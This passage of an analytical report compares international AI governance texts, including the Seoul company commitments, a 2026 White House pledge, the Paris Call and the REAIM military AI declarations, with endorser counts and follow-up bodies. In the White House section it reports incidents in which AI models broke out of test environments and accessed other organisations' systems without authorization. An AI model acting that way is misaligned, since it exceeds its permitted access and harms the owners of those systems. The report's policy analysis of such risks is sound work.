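The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company that had joined in Seoul had a safety framework on its website by then. No clause in the Political Declaration or the REAIM texts is as easy to check. The deadline had limits, however. The British government's page for the commitments, also titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added further organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. A developer joining after Paris would have had no deadline, because the text mentions only that summit. A deadline also does little for quality, since a thin document published on time meets it as well as a thorough one.

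Outsiders can only partly check the thresholds. Anyone can read a company's framework and see whether it contains any. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments also state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a framework that promised only to avoid unacceptable risk would fall short. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and it could comply while setting them so high that no model would reach them for years. Governments may offer input "as appropriate". The shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul would have given outsiders something to compare a company's choice with.

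The promise not to develop or deploy is the strongest in either track. No state promised in the military texts to abandon a system whose risks it could not control. But a breach of this promise would be very hard to detect. An observer would need to know that the model had reached a threshold, that no precautions could bring the risk back down, and that the company went ahead anyway. Outsiders can see only a public release. The rest depends on the company's own assessment, which the text makes decisive by letting a company proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A breach would be unmistakable only if a company released a model after publishing a finding of intolerable risk or, more plausibly, after an employee leaked one.

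Development is even harder to observe than release, because a company can train a model and use it internally without telling the public. Also, developers often learn what a model can do by testing it after training, when it is already developed. So the promise makes more sense as a duty to stop further work once test results look bad, which is roughly how the rest of the paragraph describes it.

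Another sentence weakens all three promises. It says that the companies' approaches to meeting the outcomes "may evolve in the future", and that they would explain any changes publicly. Read literally, this covers every numbered paragraph, including the one with the promise to stop. A company that deleted that promise from its framework without saying so would be in breach, but if it published its reasons, it could argue that it had done what it agreed to in Seoul. A clause like this was reasonable in 2024, when nobody knew how to write a good threshold, but the text could have exempted the promise to stop.

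### The later company pledges

Companies have since made several more pledges, but none cancels the Seoul commitments. Companies that signed in Seoul are therefore still committed to any part of them that a later text omits.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 have almost nothing in common with the Seoul commitments except that companies signed both. In New Delhi, companies agreed to share anonymized, aggregated findings about how people use AI, so that governments could make better policy on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both would be useful, especially in countries whose languages developers have neglected. Neither concerns severe risk, and the companies set no thresholds and did not promise to withhold any model. Their pledges had shifted from preventing danger to spreading the use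 of AI, as the government declarations had already done.

Safety returned as a subject seven months later, on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. In November, governments and companies signed the same document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The table compares both texts with Seoul.

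| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | Not among the four layers of controls | A common framework for evaluation, still to come |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | Not among the four layers | Mechanisms to shut models down |
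| Outside evaluation | "As appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator | Companies support it "where appropriate" |
| Internal governance | Roles and resources | A checking team and an independent board committee | Defined responsibilities and independent oversight |
| Publication | A safety framework | Not among the four layers | Capabilities, limitations and known risks |

#### The White House Joint Commitment

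Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the document, which sets out four layers of controls and audits similar to those in banks. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider also assesses it. A committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

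The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Seoul commitments had no such clause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause to a run of incidents at companies that signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

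The independent auditor is the clearest advance on the Seoul text, under which a company could exclude outsiders entirely. But the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so an honest auditor would have to pass weak controls that work as designed. Under the Seoul text, a company at least has to state what level of risk it would refuse to accept. The two pledges would be much stronger combined, with an auditor checking a company against its own published thresholds, but nothing in the four layers connects them.

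The president's remarks did not help. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and told reporters the models were so complex that it was very hard for anyone to come in and "get into" them. The second remark fits poorly with the agreement six companies made that day to let auditors in.

At first the commitment had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force added some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

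With these dates, the breach test can be applied again. A company with no auditor under contract on 1 January would plainly have failed, as would one without a safety framework when the Paris summit opened. A company whose committee has not met would not be in breach, because the text uses the word "aim". Stan points out that no date applies to the auditors' work, so a company could hire a firm in December and wait years for its findings. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding", but also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan correctly calls them "voluntary", since no statute or contract enforces them.

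#### The Paris Call

The signatories of the Paris Call committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to responsibility for everyone involved in AI, and to sharing information about incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

Several clauses have no counterpart in the Seoul commitments. In one, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This addresses the period before a model's public release, which Seoul covered only through each company's own risk assessments. The clause is fairly precise, since an engineer with access could check whether a company is able to halt a training run. It resembles the off switch that the Political Declaration reduced to an example in November 2023. The companies did not say when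 they would use these mechanisms.

Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promise nothing specific about it. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns without retaliation. This is one of the few commitments in any frontier text that only a government must carry out, and an employee in a signatory country could quickly check whether such a channel exists.

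Other passages make it less clear who must act, because governments and companies speak together as "we". They commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This could require a lot of developers in a country with demanding standards, but it gives them nothing to comply with where the authorities have set none. The paragraph for developers is also softer than the joint one. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", and a company could cite either phrase to refuse an evaluator.

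The most important Seoul commitment missing from the Paris Call is the promise to hold a model back. The signatories plan a common evaluation framework, with results published in a standard format, but they set no level of risk at which development should stop. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted the absence of shared risk limits. The complaint is fair, although Seoul set no shared limits either. The signatories would need a common way of measuring risk before they could set a common limit. If they build the framework, the Paris Call will have contributed something that the Seoul ministers planned and the next summit's statement left out.

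The newest pledge is much vaguer. In early December 2026, several leading developers signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. According to LaCasse, companies will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. It would be difficult to prove that a company had broken such a principle.

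### Military use

The Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the four layers of the Joint Commitment do not mention armed forces. The February 2025 statement from Paris comes closest, with a passing reference to respect for international laws "including humanitarian law". None of the seven New Delhi headings concerns defence.

The texts treat weapons as something that criminals or terrorists might build. The Seoul ministers worried about models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. The Paris Call gives particular attention to "dangerous misuse" in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. These concerns do not cover a government using a frontier model to plan air strikes. The Joint Commitment's clause on hacking applies only to access in "unintended ways", so a company could supply a model for a military cyber operation, where breaking into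 systems is the intention, and still comply with the wording.

The Seoul commitments do not formally exempt military use. They cover any highly capable general-purpose model, whoever the customer is, and ask companies to take into account the context in which people will use it. A careful company could therefore treat sale to a defence ministry as a deployment and assess it accordingly. Its risk thresholds should also align with international agreements that its home government has joined, which for most governments include the Geneva Conventions. But the commitments do not require a company to consider whether a model is reliable enough to recommend targets. Thresholds for "severe risks" are poorly suited to that question, because a model that is nowhere near able to help anyone make a virus can still misidentify a building.

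Companies are to set their thresholds with input from their home governments, which may also want to buy the models for their armed forces. The texts do not address this conflict of interest.

The commitments also leave a gap in control after a model is delivered. In the Paris Call, developers promise to be able to shut models down, but only in operations within their control. That probably excludes a copy running on a ministry's classified network, because the company may have no way to access the machine. In that case, a state that has endorsed the Political Declaration should have appropriate safeguards of its own.

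## Who endorsed which texts

Only three of the ten texts that governments have adopted in the two tracks have been endorsed by both the United States and China: the 2023 Call to Action on military AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi declaration. India has endorsed most of the frontier texts, but it does not appear on any published list of endorsers for a military text.

The table gives the latest dated total for each text. The totals exclude the EU, which joined several of the frontier texts. A dash means a government's position is unconfirmed.

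| Text | States | United States | China | Russia | India | Israel | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 (March 2024) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No | – | – | Yes |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
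| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Over 80 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 (10 November) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

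### Conflicting counts

China endorsed the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit but not the blueprint at the second. It is one of the 57 names in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported its signature at the time. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reported from Seoul that China did not endorse the second document. A Reuters story that Dawn carried in February 2026 said around 60 nations, "excluding China", had endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits, which is wrong for the first summit. The story seems to have merged the two documents.

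Sources also give different totals for the Call to Action. Courthouse News reported 60 countries on the day, and Reuters reported more than 60. The official figure of 57 is better because anyone can check it name by name.

Counts of the states endorsing the Pathways to Action differ only because they were made on different dates. Thirty-five states signed on 5 February 2026, RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45.

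The Political Declaration gained endorsers in the same way. Vice President Harris cited 31 countries at the beginning of November 2023. By the middle of the month, 45 foreign governments had joined the United States, for a total of 46, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* gives the figure without the United States. There were 54 endorsers by the time the State Department hosted a meeting for them in March 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). States could still join after that, so 54 may be too low.

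The published list of Paris Call endorsers changed within a day. On 9 November 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies, and said that the text remained open to further endorsements. The next day, Government.nl listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. It omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which may have withdrawn or may have been left out by mistake.

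### Who left REAIM and who joined

The three REAIM texts have 57, 61 and 45 endorsers. At least sixteen states that endorsed the Seoul text did not endorse the A Coruña text. The number is higher if any states endorsed the A Coruña text but not the Seoul text.

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint and 45 endorsed the Pathways, so at most 45 endorsed both. If all 45 also endorsed the Blueprint, then 16 Blueprint endorsers did not endorse the Pathways, and the Pathways had no new endorsers. If only 40 states endorsed both, then 21 Blueprint endorsers did not endorse the Pathways, and the Pathways had five new endorsers.

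Between nine and 45 states endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives a total of 61 endorsers for the Blueprint but does not list them. Two Korean outlets together named ten. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) lists South Korea, the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Sweden, Pakistan and Ukraine, and The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) adds Australia. All but the United States later endorsed the Pathways, which gives the lower limit of nine. The actual number is probably towards the top of the range, because most of the states on the Spanish list had already endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and had little obvious reason to skip the Blueprint.

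An exact calculation is possible for the first and third summits. These are the results of comparing the Spanish list with the one that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published:

| Group | Number | States and territories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed both | 33 | Armenia, Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom |
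| Call to Action only | 24 | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Estonia, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Latvia, Lithuania, Malaysia, Moldova, Mongolia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Palestine, Poland, Qatar, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, Tunisia, United States, Yemen, Zimbabwe |
| Pathways only | 12 | Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, Philippines, Senegal, Ukraine |

The total number of endorsers fell by 12, because 24 left and 12 joined. China and the United States get most of the attention, but the other 22 departures matter for REAIM's claim to be a worldwide effort. Eight members of the Arab League endorsed the Call to Action, but only Morocco endorsed the Pathways.

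More surprisingly, eight of NATO's 32 members endorsed the Call to Action but not the Pathways: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States. These governments don't object to military AI declarations in general. Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia were also among the early endorsers of the Political Declaration, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

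Tension between the United States and Europe may have played a part, and RSIS mentions the worry at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. Governments that rely heavily on American troops may have preferred not to sign a text that the United States had declined. This is a guess, and the evidence is mixed because Finland, Norway and Romania depend on the same alliance and did sign.

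### Attendance and invitations

A total of 45 endorsers is a much higher rate of endorsement if 50 governments had the chance to sign than if 150 did. For the REAIM summits, we can estimate the share of attending states that immediately endorsed the outcome.

| Summit | Attending | Endorsed at the time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | About 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | 64% |
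| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 | 41% |

The figure of 80 for The Hague is the sum of the 60 countries that signed and the 20 that, according to Courthouse News, attended without signing. The 96 for Seoul comes from Lee, while the South Korean ministry said only that more than 90 states sent representatives. TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* reports that roughly 30 countries did not back the Blueprint.

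Seoul drew the most endorsements of any REAIM summit, but a smaller share of attending countries endorsed its text than at The Hague. More countries attended Seoul, while the number of endorsements was about the same. A Coruña had the fewest endorsements and the lowest share, although its share rises to 53 percent if the ten later endorsers are included and all of them attended.

Shares have their own weakness, because the hosts decide who comes. The organizers of REAIM did not invite Russia, so its "No" in the table isn't evidence of what it thinks about audit trails or legal reviews. Totals can also differ widely within the same summit. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries backed the leaders' declaration and 27 backed the ministers' statement, mainly because the leaders' meeting was smaller, so the gap doesn't measure how popular each text was.

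The Political Declaration has 54 endorsers, a little over a quarter of the UN's 193 members. The only sensible denominator is all the world's states, because the declaration had no summit of its own at which states had to decide. Depp writes that more than half of the endorsers are European, but that the list also includes states from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and some that are not US treaty allies.

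### Why governments signed or refused

China has signed the Call to Action, the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. In The Hague it recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters. Analysts cited by Wang thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. Both can be true, because a government that wants to keep its options open has reason to prefer a forum where agreement takes years.

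DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that China and Russia avoided the Political Declaration more because of who wrote it than because of its contents. This is plausible for an American text, but the Netherlands and South Korea led the work on the Blueprint, and China refused that too, after sending a delegation and taking part in the ministerial discussion. The Blueprint's nuclear clause better explains that refusal. Neither explanation works for China's refusal of the Pathways to Action, which had no nuclear clause and no American endorsement. In all its choices so far, China has endorsed general statements and declined texts that came closer to prescribing what governments or companies should do.

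**The United States.** The United States endorsed all six texts adopted before President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and one of the four adopted since. The change of administration explains this better than any change in the texts' wording.

Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the US administration gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. But Vice President JD Vance told the summit that over-regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The statement imposed no regulations, so the administration presumably objected to its direction, including the passages on sustainability and inclusion. A year later, the same administration found it easier to accept the New Delhi declaration, which emphasized adoption.

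The United States refused to sign in A Coruña only two weeks before it signed in New Delhi, so a general dislike of multilateral declarations can't explain the refusal. Transatlantic tension may explain why some other countries held back, but the United States hasn't officially given it as a reason. However, the Pathways text called for documentation and oversight from defence ministries while the Pentagon was removing constraints on its use of AI.

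The United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with national security, according to TVC News. On the day itself, a spokesperson quoted by Reuters had said more vaguely that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that Britain's refusal could be read as a defence of what Bletchley had started. Many people suspected at the time that Britain was simply following the United States, but its later behaviour supports RUSI's reading. In 2026 Britain endorsed both the Pathways to Action and the Paris Call, which deals directly with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The United States signed neither.

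Some of the countries with the most experience of using AI in combat are missing from the military texts. Israel is not on the published lists of endorsers for the Call to Action, the Political Declaration or the Pathways. The Israeli news site Ynetnews (2023) reported that Israel opted out of the Call to Action. In November 2023, DailyAI noted that Israel and Ukraine were both missing from the Political Declaration and thought this was probably because both were using AI in their wars.

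Ukraine's later choices don't fit that theory. It endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 and the Pathways in 2026, while still fighting Russia. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had fought a war as recently as 2020, both endorsed the Call to Action. Using AI in a war may make a government more cautious about signing, but it doesn't prevent the government from doing so, and qualifiers such as "appropriate" leave a government at war considerable discretion. Israel did sign the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so its reluctance seems specific to military subjects. India's record is similar, although it has had no comparable war in this period and its government's reasons are harder to establish. Its neighbour Pakistan endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways.

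### Did weaker wording win broader support?

A common view of soft law is that the more a text commits governments to, the fewer sign it. The endorsement counts seem at first to fit this view. The New Delhi declaration, which commits governments to very little, has over 80 endorsers, while the more demanding Paris Call has nine. Among the military texts, the Pathways to Action contains detailed instructions for ministries and has a quarter fewer endorsers than the Blueprint.

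China is the best example in support of this view. It accepted the mild Call to Action but refused the Blueprint, which added a specific clause that China disliked. The two American decisions of February 2026 also support it, though one text was military and the other civilian, so the texts differed in more than wording.

Other cases count against the idea that softer texts win more support. The Blueprint was firmer than the Call to Action but had more endorsers, 61 against 57, even though China did not endorse it. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm, and both the United States and China signed it. The softer Paris statement had 58 signatories, more than twice as many as Bletchley, but it lost two of the governments most closely involved in frontier AI. Britain, one of the two, said the text was too weak.

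The totals also rise when the wording stays the same. The Pathways went from 35 endorsers to 45 and the Political Declaration from 31 to 54 with no change to the text. The Paris Call went from six to nine with only "verification" added to a list of priorities. Governments often need time to consult their ministries, and diplomats keep asking them to endorse. Over 40 percent of the Political Declaration's endorsers joined after the revised version was launched. Softer wording may have helped to attract them, but anyone who compares an early count of one text with a late count of another will mistake the effect of time for an effect of wording.

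A refusal to sign may also have little to do with the text. France did not sign the September 2026 appeal that Le Monde Informatique reported, but the Paris Call, which France hosted, cited the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as groundwork for its own commitments. If that is the same appeal, as seems likely, France had no major objection to its substance. It may have wanted to lead an initiative instead of joining one.

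There is a trade-off between specific wording and wide endorsement, but it is weaker than the totals suggest. A specific clause can lead a particular government to refuse, as the nuclear clause apparently did with China. It is much less clear that vague wording wins over governments that would otherwise refuse. The Pathways dropped the nuclear clause, one of the most important provisions in the military track, and China still did not sign.

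### The companies

Company signatures need to be counted separately from those of governments, because a company can make promises about its models that no government can, and it can sign a text that its own government has refused to sign.

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. By February 2025, the British government's list also included 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, for a total of twenty.

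Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax are the three Chinese companies among the twenty that joined the Seoul commitments. China's government, however, signed neither of the declarations from the same summit. The company commitments therefore cover some Chinese developers, which the government declarations do not, but Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among the signatories.

The nine companies on the Dutch list for the Paris Call are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only five of these had joined in Seoul, so three quarters of the Seoul group did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc reports that Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from the list, which includes no Chinese companies.

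| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024–25 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No |

The Paris Call covers less of the industry than the number of companies suggests. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, Black Forest Labs is known for image generators, and Hugging Face mainly runs a platform where other people share models. Hugging Face's support is useful because so many downloadable models pass through its site. But a promise to shut down a dangerous frontier model during training matters most when it comes from a company that trains such models, so the support of several smaller companies does not make up for Google's absence.

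Google and Meta have accepted other voluntary pledges. Both did so in Seoul, and Meta also signed the White House's Joint Commitment six weeks before the Paris meeting. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call even though the US government did not.

The Canadian list also names four civil-society supporters: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's safety organization), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. Most of the developers' commitments in the Paris Call do not apply to such groups, so they should not be added to the company total. They can still help with the shared evaluation methods that the signatories want to build.

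## What follow-up each track created

By spring 2024, the Political Declaration had a plenary of endorsing states, three working groups and a plan for annual conferences. The United States has since suspended the whole effort. REAIM, which needs a volunteer host for each summit, has a fourth scheduled.

Follow-up can take the form of repeat meetings, working groups or permanent institutions. Repeat meetings last as long as someone offers to host them. Working groups carry out a task between meetings, usually with people lent by their members. Permanent institutions have their own staff, so their work continues even if the meetings stop. The military track has relied mostly on meetings and working groups. On the frontier track, Britain, the United States and Japan all announced national institutes within a few months of the Bletchley summit.

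### The Political Declaration's plenary and working groups

The endorsing states met on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, outside Washington. Akin Gump counted 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 governments had endorsed the declaration and 14 came as observers, so eight of the 54 endorsers did not attend. The agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice. In one session, delegates went through the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for American defence officials.

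Before the meeting, a State Department official had told Breaking Defense about a larger plan, in which the plenary would be the first of an indefinite series of annual conferences, with other endorsing states hosting later ones. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops and wargames and report to the next plenary, which would set the agenda for the coming year. The official also said that preparing for the meeting was useful because each government had to work out which of its agencies was responsible for the subject.

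The delegates created three working groups, which between them covered nine of the declaration's ten measures:

| Working group | Leaders | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care, audit, training |
| Oversight | Austria, later joined by Germany | Legal reviews, senior oversight, bias |

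The United States took the most technical group. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the Americans had a "particular comparative advantage" there. The choice was sensible, but it left the group that most needed engineering expertise dependent on the country that had also organized the plenary.

It is hard to find anything the groups produced. Bruun and colleagues list the groups' tasks as technical exchanges, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria wrote that it and Germany had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices" in the oversight group, but it mentioned no standard, model procedure or joint report. UN Web TV promised "concrete solutions" in its description of a side event on the declaration, but its examples were again exchanges and capacity-building (help for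 governments that lack expertise).

The meetings were also closed. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, told Breaking Defense that the format let governments discuss their challenges. Officials are probably franker about their problems in private. But if a closed process ends before it publishes anything, states that did not attend get nothing from it.

#### How the United States suspended the effort

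The delegates had expected to reconvene in 2025, at a place still to be chosen. Just Security reports that the process stopped with the change of administration that year, after one plenary and the creation of the working groups. It gives no exact date and cites no official announcement.

The new administration continued to cite the declaration for a while. In its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, the United States presented it as a "forum for government-to-government dialogue" with 58 members as of March. The United States also opposed any new regulatory process at the UN in that submission, so the declaration was useful as evidence that an alternative already existed. Membership had stopped growing by then. Bruun and colleagues also count 58 members at the end of December 2024, four more than at the plenary.

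Other governments remained interested. The European Union's *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*, also from 2025, called the declaration and REAIM complementary and "highly important". All the member states had endorsed the declaration, and three of them (Austria, Germany and Portugal) were leading or helping to lead working groups. The original plan had invited these governments to offer to host the second plenary, but none is known to have done so.

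### REAIM's consultations, commission and hosts

REAIM began with less formal follow-up. The A Coruña text calls REAIM a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas", which fairly describes how it has worked between summits.

Regional consultations took place in 2024 and again in 2025, and Kenya hosted the African meeting both times. The second round consisted of five consultations facilitated by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. According to UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands ran them in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan.

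These consultations produced a public report, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as covering national policies, procurement, incident response and crisis management. In a tabletop exercise, participants considered which assurances a buyer should demand for different military AI systems, and the report breaks down their priorities by region and type of system. Ministries that didn't take part can still use this material. The Political Declaration's working groups are not known to have published as much.

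The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain was a working group of experts. The first REAIM summit asked for it, and the Dutch government gave it a two-year mandate. Its task was to explain what responsible military AI means, what it requires at each stage of a system's life, and how governments should oversee it. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, during a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. Bruun and colleagues point out that the launch helped REAIM stay active while its third summit was delayed.

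The report contained separate recommendations for states, armed forces and industry. RSIS found only two of its five core recommendations in the text that governments adopted in A Coruña. Two of the three omissions concerned follow-up. The commission had proposed a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts to help countries build their skills. RSIS thinks states were wary of the resources that new multilateral platforms require, which is plausible because many small foreign ministries already struggle to staff current talks. Still, governments had asked for expert advice on how to continue their work, and they declined the main institutional part of it.

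#### Finding a fourth host

The summits have therefore continued one at a time. At the end of December 2024, more than three months after the Seoul summit, no state had publicly committed to hosting the third, according to Bruun and colleagues. Spain then agreed to host it in A Coruña, but held it months later than planned. RSIS judged that the summits had lost some momentum in the meantime, and that this one had ended with no indication of another. Some observers expected A Coruña to be the last.

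In June 2026, Kenya announced at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi. It was a natural candidate because it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and the African consultations. Just Security suggests that the organizers use the summit to give countries in the global south better access to the companies and researchers developing the technology. This would also give the summit a purpose beyond producing a fourth outcome document.

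### UNIDIR's centre and industry framework

UNIDIR has advised each REAIM host since before the first summit, which provided some of the continuity that the summits lacked. On 17 June 2026 it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. Just Security describes the centre as a permanent platform for research, dialogue and capacity-building. The centre is the closest thing the military track has to a permanent institution, although it belongs to the UN and neither REAIM nor the Political Declaration created it.

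The centre does part of what the Global Commission proposed. It can keep expertise in one place and bring people together between summits, but it cannot commit governments to attend or negotiate. Just Security rightly notes that it cannot replace a process among states.

UNIDIR's other 2026 initiative, the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that supply armed forces. It is also meant to help governments buy AI systems responsibly. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched it at A Coruña, and Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation collaborated on it.

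The framework is still in development. After the launch, UNIDIR was looking for companies to help develop it, and said that collaboration "does not imply endorsement or entail binding commitments". Microsoft's participation is therefore not comparable to its signature on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. However, the framework is the first follow-up on the military side aimed mainly at the companies whose design decisions determine how a system behaves.

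### The International AI Safety Report

The frontier track's most regular publication is a scientific report on advanced AI. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair it. The report summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available precautions work. Its mandate does not include recommending policies.

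Independent experts write the report and decide its final content. A separate advisory panel, with members nominated by about thirty countries and several international organizations, comments on the drafts. Governments can therefore influence the report but cannot veto an inconvenient finding. This arrangement also makes it easier for governments to take part, because they do not have to defend every sentence.

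The International AI Safety Report first appeared as an interim edition, in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Bruun and colleagues count that edition among the summit's four key developments. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates came out in autumn 2025, because a yearly report on this subject is partly out of date when it appears. The second full edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

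The International AI Safety Report counts here as the product of a standing working group. Its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, so Britain does most of the organizing, though experts and governments from many countries contribute. The report continued to cover severe risks when the summit declarations turned to other subjects.

Bengio's group now has a counterpart at the UN, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in early 2026. According to Bruun and colleagues, the panel will have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Like Bengio's group, it will assess evidence without prescribing policy. It has a firmer mandate because all UN members created it by resolution, and its subject is broader, covering opportunities as well as risks. Governments may eventually ask why they need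 both. For now, Bengio's group has the advantage of two years of published work.

### The AI institutes and their network

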